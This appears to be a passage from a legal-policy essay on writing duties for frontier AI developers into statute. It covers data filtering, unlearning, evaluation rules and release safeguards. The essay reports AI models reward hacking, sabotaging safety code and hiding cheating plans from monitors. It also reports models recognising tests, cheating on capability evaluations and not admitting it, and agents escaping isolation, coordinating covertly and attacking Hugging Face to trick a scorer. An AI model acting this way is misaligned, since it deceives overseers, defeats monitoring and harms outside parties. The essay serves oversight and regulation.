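Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of one subject and keeps the rest. It would be far more convenient than filtering the training data, because the developer could decide what to remove after seeing what the model can do. One well-regarded technique, circuit breaking, changes the weights so that text on the dangerous subject produces scrambled activity inside the model, while the model processes ordinary text as before.

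O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and it made the model fail even when the passage it was given contained the answer. But its protection wore off quickly under further training, including training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which someone with no interest in weapons might do. Combining the two methods worked best against most attacks. No model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the relevant passages.

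In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested more directly whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it. They trained a model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first set. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still get some value from unlearning, since outsiders can't retrain the model at will. A court should give unlearning little credit if the weights are published. Teaching the model false facts about dangerous biology also failed when O'Brien and colleagues tried it, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

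### Training a smaller model

A model learns dangerous facts along with everything else, so a developer can also limit how many it learns by training it with less computing power. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this in their experiment. They trained their models only until the models answered half of the public biology questions correctly, and used the rest of their budget for filtering.

Cutting training compute reduces a model's general ability but, as o1-mini showed, does not reliably limit a particular skill. A cap on compute also works only until someone finds a better training method. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one, using about the same compute but much more text, and the smaller model did better on a wide range of tests.

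Scaling up in steps is a more useful version of the same precaution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. If a small run goes badly, the company has wasted much less than if a full run had. But a small run may give no warning of problems in a larger one, just as Claude Opus 4.6 gave little warning of how many Firefox exploits Mythos Preview would write.

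### Rewards and training environments

Rewards mostly change a model's propensities. A reward based on users' ratings, for example, helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, is more dangerous. A model might alter the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed a model documents describing such cheats and then trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in ways that had not been rewarded. When it was given code from a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.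 Developers therefore have a tested precaution that requires adding one sentence to a prompt.

Other sensible-looking precautions can backfire. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, also in 2025, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the penalty was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plan. A statute requiring developers to punish every sign of bad intent would have made the model harder to supervise.

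Reward choices are cheaper to revise than pretraining. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before going beyond a task. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to run new reinforcement learning on the same underlying model, which would preserve the expensive pretraining. A developer could not remove a virology skill acquired in pretraining this way.

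Developers also choose the environments in which agents practise, such as simulated computers and programming projects, and could leave out any that reward breaking into systems. By Anthropic's account, though, Mythos Preview became good at exploits without explicit training in them, so leaving out those environments would not have prevented the skill. How much such environments would add to the skill is hard to say without paired experiments like those on filtering.

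The environment also determines how much damage a model can do during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their confinement. Help Net Security reports that the tighter rules caused significant costs and delays, and that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. These precautions protect outsiders during training without making the finished model less capable.

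### When a plaintiff can plead a different training method

An injured person who sues over a pathogen made with a model's help would need to show a reasonable alternative design, and filtering the training data is now the best candidate at the training stage. The plaintiff could describe the method, point to its low cost and cite experiments that found no loss of general ability.

The developer could respond that the larger of the two published experiments with a stated model size used a model with 6.9 billion weights, and that WMDP-Bio measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to rescue a failing laboratory experiment. The plaintiff would also have to prove causation by showing that a filtered model, perhaps with a search tool, would not have helped the attacker just as much.

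In the pathogen example, which uses invented figures, the expected annual harm was $1 million if the developer kept the model behind safeguards and $20 million if it published the weights. Suppose that filtering the training data costs $2 million, including the loss to legitimate biology, and halves the expected harm in either case. Filtering then prevents $10 million of expected harm if the developer publishes the weights and $500,000 if it doesn't, so under the Hand formula only a developer that publishes the weights has to filter. But a developer can't filter text out of a model already trained on it, so it must decide before training whether it might ever publish the weights. If it leaves the question open, it should probably filter.

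The developer might also argue that nobody else in the industry does more. O'Brien and colleagues report that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what the filtering removed, how much, or how well it worked, so the industry's custom would be hard to establish. Custom is not a complete defence in any case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a device that is available and plainly worth having.

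For other dangers, there is no tested method to plead. Filtering out everything that helps a model find software flaws would also remove much of its programming knowledge. For deception, nobody knows which documents to remove, though Chen and colleagues suggest trying papers on how AI systems could scheme or sabotage. In these cases, the only precaution left at training is to train a weaker model or none.

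American product liability law deals poorly with claims that a product should not have been built at all. The Restatement says courts should not condemn whole categories of widely used products, such as alcohol or firearms, and makes an exception only for manifestly unreasonable designs. Courts therefore rarely accept not building the product as an alternative design. A legislature that wants developers to hold back a training run in some circumstances has to write that into the statute.

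### Binding the developer before anyone knows the danger

A statute that names the dangerous capabilities solves part of the foreseeability problem. It can also choose an event that anyone can observe, such as the start of a training run above a certain size, and specify what the developer must have in place by then, so that the developer can comply without predicting the model's skills.

California's vetoed SB 1047 remains the clearest American example. Before it began training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

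- protect the model against theft and tampering
- be able to shut it down fully and promptly
- write a safety and security protocol, setting out how it would test for the ability to cause critical harm and when it would shut the model down
- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send one to the state attorney general

Separate duties to test the model applied before the developer used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, or released it.

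Earlier drafts let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model would lack hazardous capabilities. Legislators were right to drop this exemption, because it would have rewarded developers for making confident predictions about things that are very hard to predict. Under the later text, the attorney general could ask a court for an order at any time, but could seek the large fines only after a breach had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 later kept the published plan but not the shutdown requirement.

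In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding requirement for reinforcement learning, a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The company has to make the argument, so a training run can't go ahead if the evidence is missing. Under an ordinary duty of care, the enforcer would have to prove that the run was unreasonable.

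The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI thinks a developer should be able to show about a training run. Its graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, which fits Baker's result. The developer should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested and block the run if that rate exceeds a set level. It should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

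An inspector could verify compliance with most of OpenAI's September guidelines in a few days, which makes them better material for a statute than a general instruction to train safely. The blogger thezvi was not sure that they would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full. They cover neither pretraining, where the virology skill comes from, nor deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

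Both leading companies have since proposed rules that apply before or during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law requiring risk assessments. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model, and that regulators could block the training if they found the risk unacceptable.

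OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure that level mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is useful as a trigger because a developer can measure it during training without testing for any particular weapon. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

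### The pauses of 2026

Developers have shown in 2026 that they can stop training, at least for weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it secured its research systems. The company cited the July attack and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach its highest category of cyber risk.

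Anthropic took a different view that month, saying that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if a developer followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed a pause of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning.

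OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, after a research model used a misconfiguration to reach the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed on 1 October with internet access barred for frontier training. Later that month, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A pause evidently gives a company time to fix known problems, but the company may still miss others.

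Anthropic's most recent delay is different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its alignment work and the protection of its weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues and that the company will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. According to Mathur, Amodei said six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

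The conditions for restarting are the most useful part of these episodes for a drafter. A statute could require a developer to write down in advance what would make it stop a training run and what conditions would have to be met before it resumed. At present each company decides for itself, and the public usually learns about it afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

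The pauses may also become evidence in court. US federal evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a company's later precautions to prove that it was careless before, but they allow that evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. After this year's pauses, a frontier developer would find it hard to claim that a major training run cannot be interrupted.

### Officials inside research decisions

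David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. The complaint is serious. Researchers change data and rewards constantly, and an official who had to approve each change would slow the work, see trade secrets and probably understand less than the people asking for permission. Rules also go out of date. If a regulator had required keyword filters after *Deep Ignorance*, the required method would have been outdated within half a year, once researchers could filter by token.

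Kahn (2026), who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That's true, but carmakers submit a finished design for testing, while a rule on training would regulate the research itself. The better reply is that officials don't need to choose the data or the rewards. Under SB 1047, the developer would have written its own protocol, and the attorney general could have sued if it was missing or ignored. A safety case works in much the same way, with someone outside the team reading the argument at a few fixed points. OpenAI already requires reviews between stages, and in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capabilities.

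This reply does not fully cover Amodei's own proposal. If a regulator can forbid a training run, an official's judgment replaces the developer's at the most important moment, and the official must rely on evidence that even the developer finds hard to interpret. The power would be easier to defend if the law limited it to stated grounds, such as a missing shutdown procedure or a failed security test, and let the developer appeal quickly. Smaller companies may also suspect that the leaders want rules they already meet.

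Approval also creates a problem for injured people, because a developer would cite the regulator's clearance of its training run as proof of care. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care that a jury can still reject, but a statute can give compliance more or less weight. Mynavi News reports that Amodei would keep companies liable for harm caused by lack of due care even when they had followed the rules. A drafter who agrees should state in the statute that compliance does not rule out liability.

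## Turning the design duty into duties on evaluation

A platform knows it built autoplay, but a developer usually learns that a model can rescue a failed virology experiment only when somebody tests for it. A duty on developers therefore has to require testing where KOSA relies on foreseeability.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court upheld a verdict against makers of asbestos insulation. The evidence suggested that none of them had tested its effects on the workers who installed it. The court held the makers to the knowledge of an expert and required testing in proportion to the danger. A frontier AI statute could similarly treat developers as knowing whatever a reasonable test would have revealed. A company that never tested its model for a virology skill would then be no better off than one that tested and found it.

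The Hand formula gives a rough idea of how much testing is reasonable. In the invented pathogen example, publishing the weights raises the expected annual harm from $1 million to $20 million. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model that has a 10% chance of having the skill, and a test would detect the skill 80% of the time. If a positive result made the developer keep the weights private, the test would reduce expected annual harm by 0.1 × 0.8 × $19 million, or $1.52 million, so the developer should run it if it costs $500,000. A careless test that detected the skill only 20% of the time would reduce expected annual harm by $380,000. Testing prevents no harm if the developer would publish the weights regardless of the result, so the statute has to attach consequences to results.

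### What the clause has to specify

A clause that requires only "reasonable evaluation" leaves the important choices to the developer: which dangers to test for, when to test, how hard to try, whether to test with or without safeguards, who does the testing, and what action each result leads to.

The list of dangers to test for should not depend on what the model is for. Coding tests alone would not have shown how well Meta's Code World Model did on virology. A statute can name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and add a duty to investigate unexpected signs of other dangers.

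A single test before launch comes too late for anything that happens in training or internal use, and it misses abilities that users later draw out with better tools. Companies increasingly test throughout development, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A rule could follow Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which called for a new assessment when a model's effective training compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

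Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out an ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Low effort produces a low score and a reassuring report. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack in just over five hours. The institute had spent five months building the test, and it still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A statute can require testers to try at least as hard as a well-funded attacker plausibly would, and to record the time, computing power and number of attempts they used. It cannot list the right prompts, and it should not name a particular test, because a test that models solve at the first attempt no longer distinguishes between them.

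The institute switched the safeguards off to find out what the model could do, whereas the security company Gray Swan tests the safeguards themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past them. For chemical weapons, the figure is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, which is a simplification, an attacker who made 20 attempts would get through at least once about 69% of the time against the first model and 25% against the second. A clause that limits safeguard failures therefore has to specify how many attempts it assumes.

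### A threshold from OpenAI's framework

Frontier developers already use capability thresholds to tie evaluation results to actions. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

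For self-improvement, Critical means that a model could fully automate AI research. The danger to others is indirect, in that a company with such a model might produce new capabilities faster than anyone could check them. The framework describes two signs that a model has reached this level. The earlier sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The later one is a full generation of progress in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer could measure the later sign only after the danger had arrived. Catching the danger in time would require a test for the earlier sign.

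METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against this threshold in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding tools. METR judged that the model did not reach Critical, though measurement was the weak point of the assessment. A statute could require developers to provide all of this access, including the version without guardrails, which many outside testers never get.

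METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's estimate was imprecise but usable, at 2 hours 42 minutes with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

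GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
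| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

If a statute required extra precautions above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold on the standard method and above it on the other two, although its behaviour was the same in each case. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and based its judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

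No scoring rule fixes this, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the AI Security Institute checked cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A statute should require the developer to close the loophole and run the test again, rather than prescribe a scoring rule. If the developer can't do this, it should report the result under every scoring method and explain why it believes the model is below the threshold.

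### The biology trial

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. The most direct way to test this is to have novices use the model in a laboratory, rather than rely on its test scores.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used harmless materials to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on their own on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed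 the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The trial is too small to prove that a model gives novices no help, though a developer could cite these figures as proof. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. A combined analysis, which the researchers added afterwards, put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no benefit.

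Participants also did not make full use of the models. Two in five in the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would presumably make real attempts harder with or without AI.

The trial shows that test scores can overstate what a novice gains from a model, since models of that period already beat experts on some written biology tests. But requiring a laboratory trial by statute before each release would be slow. This trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A more workable rule would have a high score on the quick written test trigger the precautions, and let the developer relax them if a well-designed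 trial later shows that the model helps novices little.

### Models that recognise tests

Any of these results could mislead if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how reliably models recognise evaluations and which evaluations are easiest to recognise. For a capability threshold, the most worrying form of this behaviour is sandbagging, which Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* defines as underperforming on capability tests.

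Models can often tell test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Given one of each kind of prompt, the detector would pick the test at least 70% of the time in every model, against 50% for guessing. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

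The effect on behaviour is less clear. When Anthropic suppressed an internal signal of test recognition in one of its Claude models, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. That suggests the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding work. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. They did 10 to 37 percentage points worse on the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

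This seems to be because some models guessed wrongly what the test measured. Models that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

Some evidence suggests that test recognition is a limited problem. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behavior. It also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If that holds, test recognition is a bigger obstacle for a duty over propensities than for one over capabilities, which should somewhat reassure drafters worried about weapons.

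A statute should still not rely on one kind of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits, in which AI agents with large amounts of computing power search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A statute could require developers to publish how often a model recognised each test as a test, so that a regulator would know which results to discount.

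### Harm during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluations of several models' hacking skills themselves caused harm. The main model tested was built for internal research and not intended for release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents using the board and 700 joining the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

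The design of the test contributed, because agents with very large reasoning budgets kept looking for ways to finish tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

OpenAI had also not applied to these tests the protections that it used elsewhere. The versions it offers customers have system prompts, classifiers and automatic review. Monitors that read a model's reasoning covered many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after the event, when it already knew what to look for. Staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt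 with a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on others.

A duty that began at release would not have applied to any of this. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the model, and no user had asked for the attack. A plaintiff suing in negligence could reasonably argue that OpenAI breached its duty of care, because it was already using the missing monitors on other work. But much of the damage may be economic, and courts are less willing to hear claims for economic loss. A suit could also be brought only after the next security breach.

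The duty must therefore cover how a developer runs its tests as well as whether it runs them. A clause could require the developer to:

- isolate test systems from the internet and from one another, and keep checking that the isolation works
- monitor agents live, with someone on call who has the authority to stop the test
- let agents give up on a task, and limit how long they can keep trying
- pass warning signs to the people who decide whether testing continues

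OpenAI has since adopted much of this. It requires monitoring of all training and evaluation that involves tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Testers can follow these rules and still test a model without safeguards, because they can remove its refusals and filters while keeping the network isolation and the monitor. A monitor that stops a run may lower the score, and testers can note that in the results. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic has reported agents escaping test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

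### Incentives not to look

Critics of mandatory testing say it punishes developers who test well, because finding a dangerous capability adds to their burdens. A duty to test answers most of this objection, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's similar worry about capability triggers, if spending or training compute determines who must test.

The rule borrowed from *Borel* gives developers a further reason to test, because they would be responsible for what a proper test would have found. A legislature could also set lower penalties for developers that find a danger and report it promptly. Records of elicitation effort help guard against half-hearted testing, though a regulator needs some expertise to read them.

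Whether a developer has reason to teach to the test depends on what the test measures. On a test of dangerous capability, the developer wants a low score, so it has no reason to train the model on the questions. The risk there is weak elicitation. On a test of propensity, the developer wants a good score and can get one by training the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about Anthropic and asks for third parties to confirm that the company does not train against its own alignment tests.

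Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which helps with the simplest version of the problem. A good score can still be ambiguous, however. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figure may well reflect better training. But METR had warned in June that it might worry more if OpenAI's future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that ruling this out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

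### Outside evaluators and audits

Outside evaluators are the usual remedy for both problems, but they currently work on the developer's terms. METR's June report needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says its three investigators spent six days in total at the company.

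The newest arrangements go further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four organisations would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them, the non-profit Transluce. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to at least one internal model. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. An internal-only model drove the July breach, so this restriction covers the kind of case in which the public most needs an outside account. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

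Even a good outside test may change little if nobody has to respond to it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action. The study could count only what companies documented, so it may have missed some fixes, but a fix that nobody can verify is little better than none for someone drafting a law.

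A statute can close some of these gaps without imposing a large burden. It can give accredited evaluators a right to test the version without safeguards, and let the developer redact trade secrets and dangerous details but not conclusions. It can also require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing within a fixed time. In an audit, which some existing laws already require in some form, the auditor instead checks that the developer ran the tests it reported, with the effort it claimed, kept the monitors on, and did what its own thresholds called for. The auditor doesn't need to be able to hack a network or judge a virology answer to do this.

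## Turning the design duty into duties on release and internal use

At release, a duty over a dangerous capability comes closest to KOSA's duty over autoplay, because the developer is working with parts it can name and change. Filters, account monitoring, identity checks, tools and access tiers (rules about which customers get which functions) are mostly outside the weights, so the company can adjust them in days without retraining the model.

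### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, apparently one underlying model with different safeguards. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

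If the two products use the same weights, any difference in what users can get from them comes from the safeguards. An enforcer could compare them much as a platform compares users with and without autoplay. Someone injured through the looser product would not have to devise a reasonable alternative design, because the developer already sells one. The developer would reply that some customers need what the stricter version blocks, such as security staff testing their own networks, and a jury could weigh that. The developer would have more trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable after describing it in its own system card.

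In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its safeguard consists largely of limiting who has access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group. A duty over that arrangement would cover how the company chooses the group, checks identities, keeps records and withdraws access. Courts are familiar with such questions because pharmacies and gun dealers face similar ones.

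Restricting access can also hurt defenders. The skill that finds a flaw also helps to patch it, so a hospital's security team without access loses a tool that its attackers may eventually get elsewhere. The developer can reduce this harm by admitting qualified defenders quickly, so a regulator has reason to look at waiting times as well as at who gets in.

### How well safeguards hold

Turning off autoplay affects ordinary users, who mostly carry on as before and watch a little less, but safeguards have to work against people who try to defeat them and learn from failure. A test on ordinary customers can show how often a filter gets in the way of legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers, but it gives little evidence of how long the filter would delay a determined attacker.

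Gray Swan's test results suggest that an attacker who keeps trying will often get past a model's safeguards, but only if the company never reacts. A company that hosts its model can suspend the attacker's account.

Suppose that the developer's monitoring detects 30% of failed attempts (an invented figure) and suspends the user each time. At Gray Swan's rates for chemical weapons, an attacker would get through before losing the account about 17% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and about 5% against GPT-6.2 Astra. With five accounts, the chances rise to about 60% and 21%. Identity checks that limit the number of accounts therefore matter, and a clause that regulated only the filter would leave out much of the protection. A drafter could require developers to measure how often their monitoring catches such attempts and to report the result with the filter's failure rate.

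### A decision not to release

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's propensities, specifically its poor results on honesty and on asking permission. Checking customers' identities would not have helped much, because these problems could arise even with an honest customer. Removing the model's tools might have helped, since a model that can only write text has fewer ways to exceed its instructions, but customers would have lost much of what they wanted the model for.

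This was OpenAI's own decision. A company under more pressure from its rivals could have released the model with a warning. A statute could usefully require a developer to decide in advance which results would stop a release, and to record its decision whether or not it releases the model. Otherwise an enforcer sees only the released models and has nothing to compare them with.

Cancelling a public release also does not prevent a company from using the model itself.

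### Published weights

When a developer publishes weights, the filters and account checks stay on its servers. Trained refusals are released with the weights, but others can train them away cheaply, and even filtering the training data does not stop every attacker.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to correct a mistake. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The continuing part of KOSA's duty, which covers "implementation", then applies to very little. Nearly all of the care has to go into the decision to publish, which the developer should make on the assumption that someone capable will remove every safeguard.

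Outsiders can study published model weights, run them on private data and adapt them without anyone's permission, and smaller companies depend on them. For most models these benefits are large and weigh heavily against restrictions, but they weigh less where a test shows a serious weapons capability that existing open models lack. A developer that is unsure can first offer the model through an interface, spend some months watching what people try to do with it, and publish the weights later.

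### Internal use

A duty that begins at release would not cover incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

In internal use, an agent's permissions, passwords and network access are still identifiable parts, much like design features, and a company can change them faster than it can change a public product. But internal use has no event like a launch. Staff start using a model gradually, first in an experiment and then in ordinary work, and outsiders cannot tell when. A statute therefore needs another trigger for the duty, such as the first use outside an isolated test environment. The safety review that OpenAI now holds before a model moves from research to use by employees would also work well.

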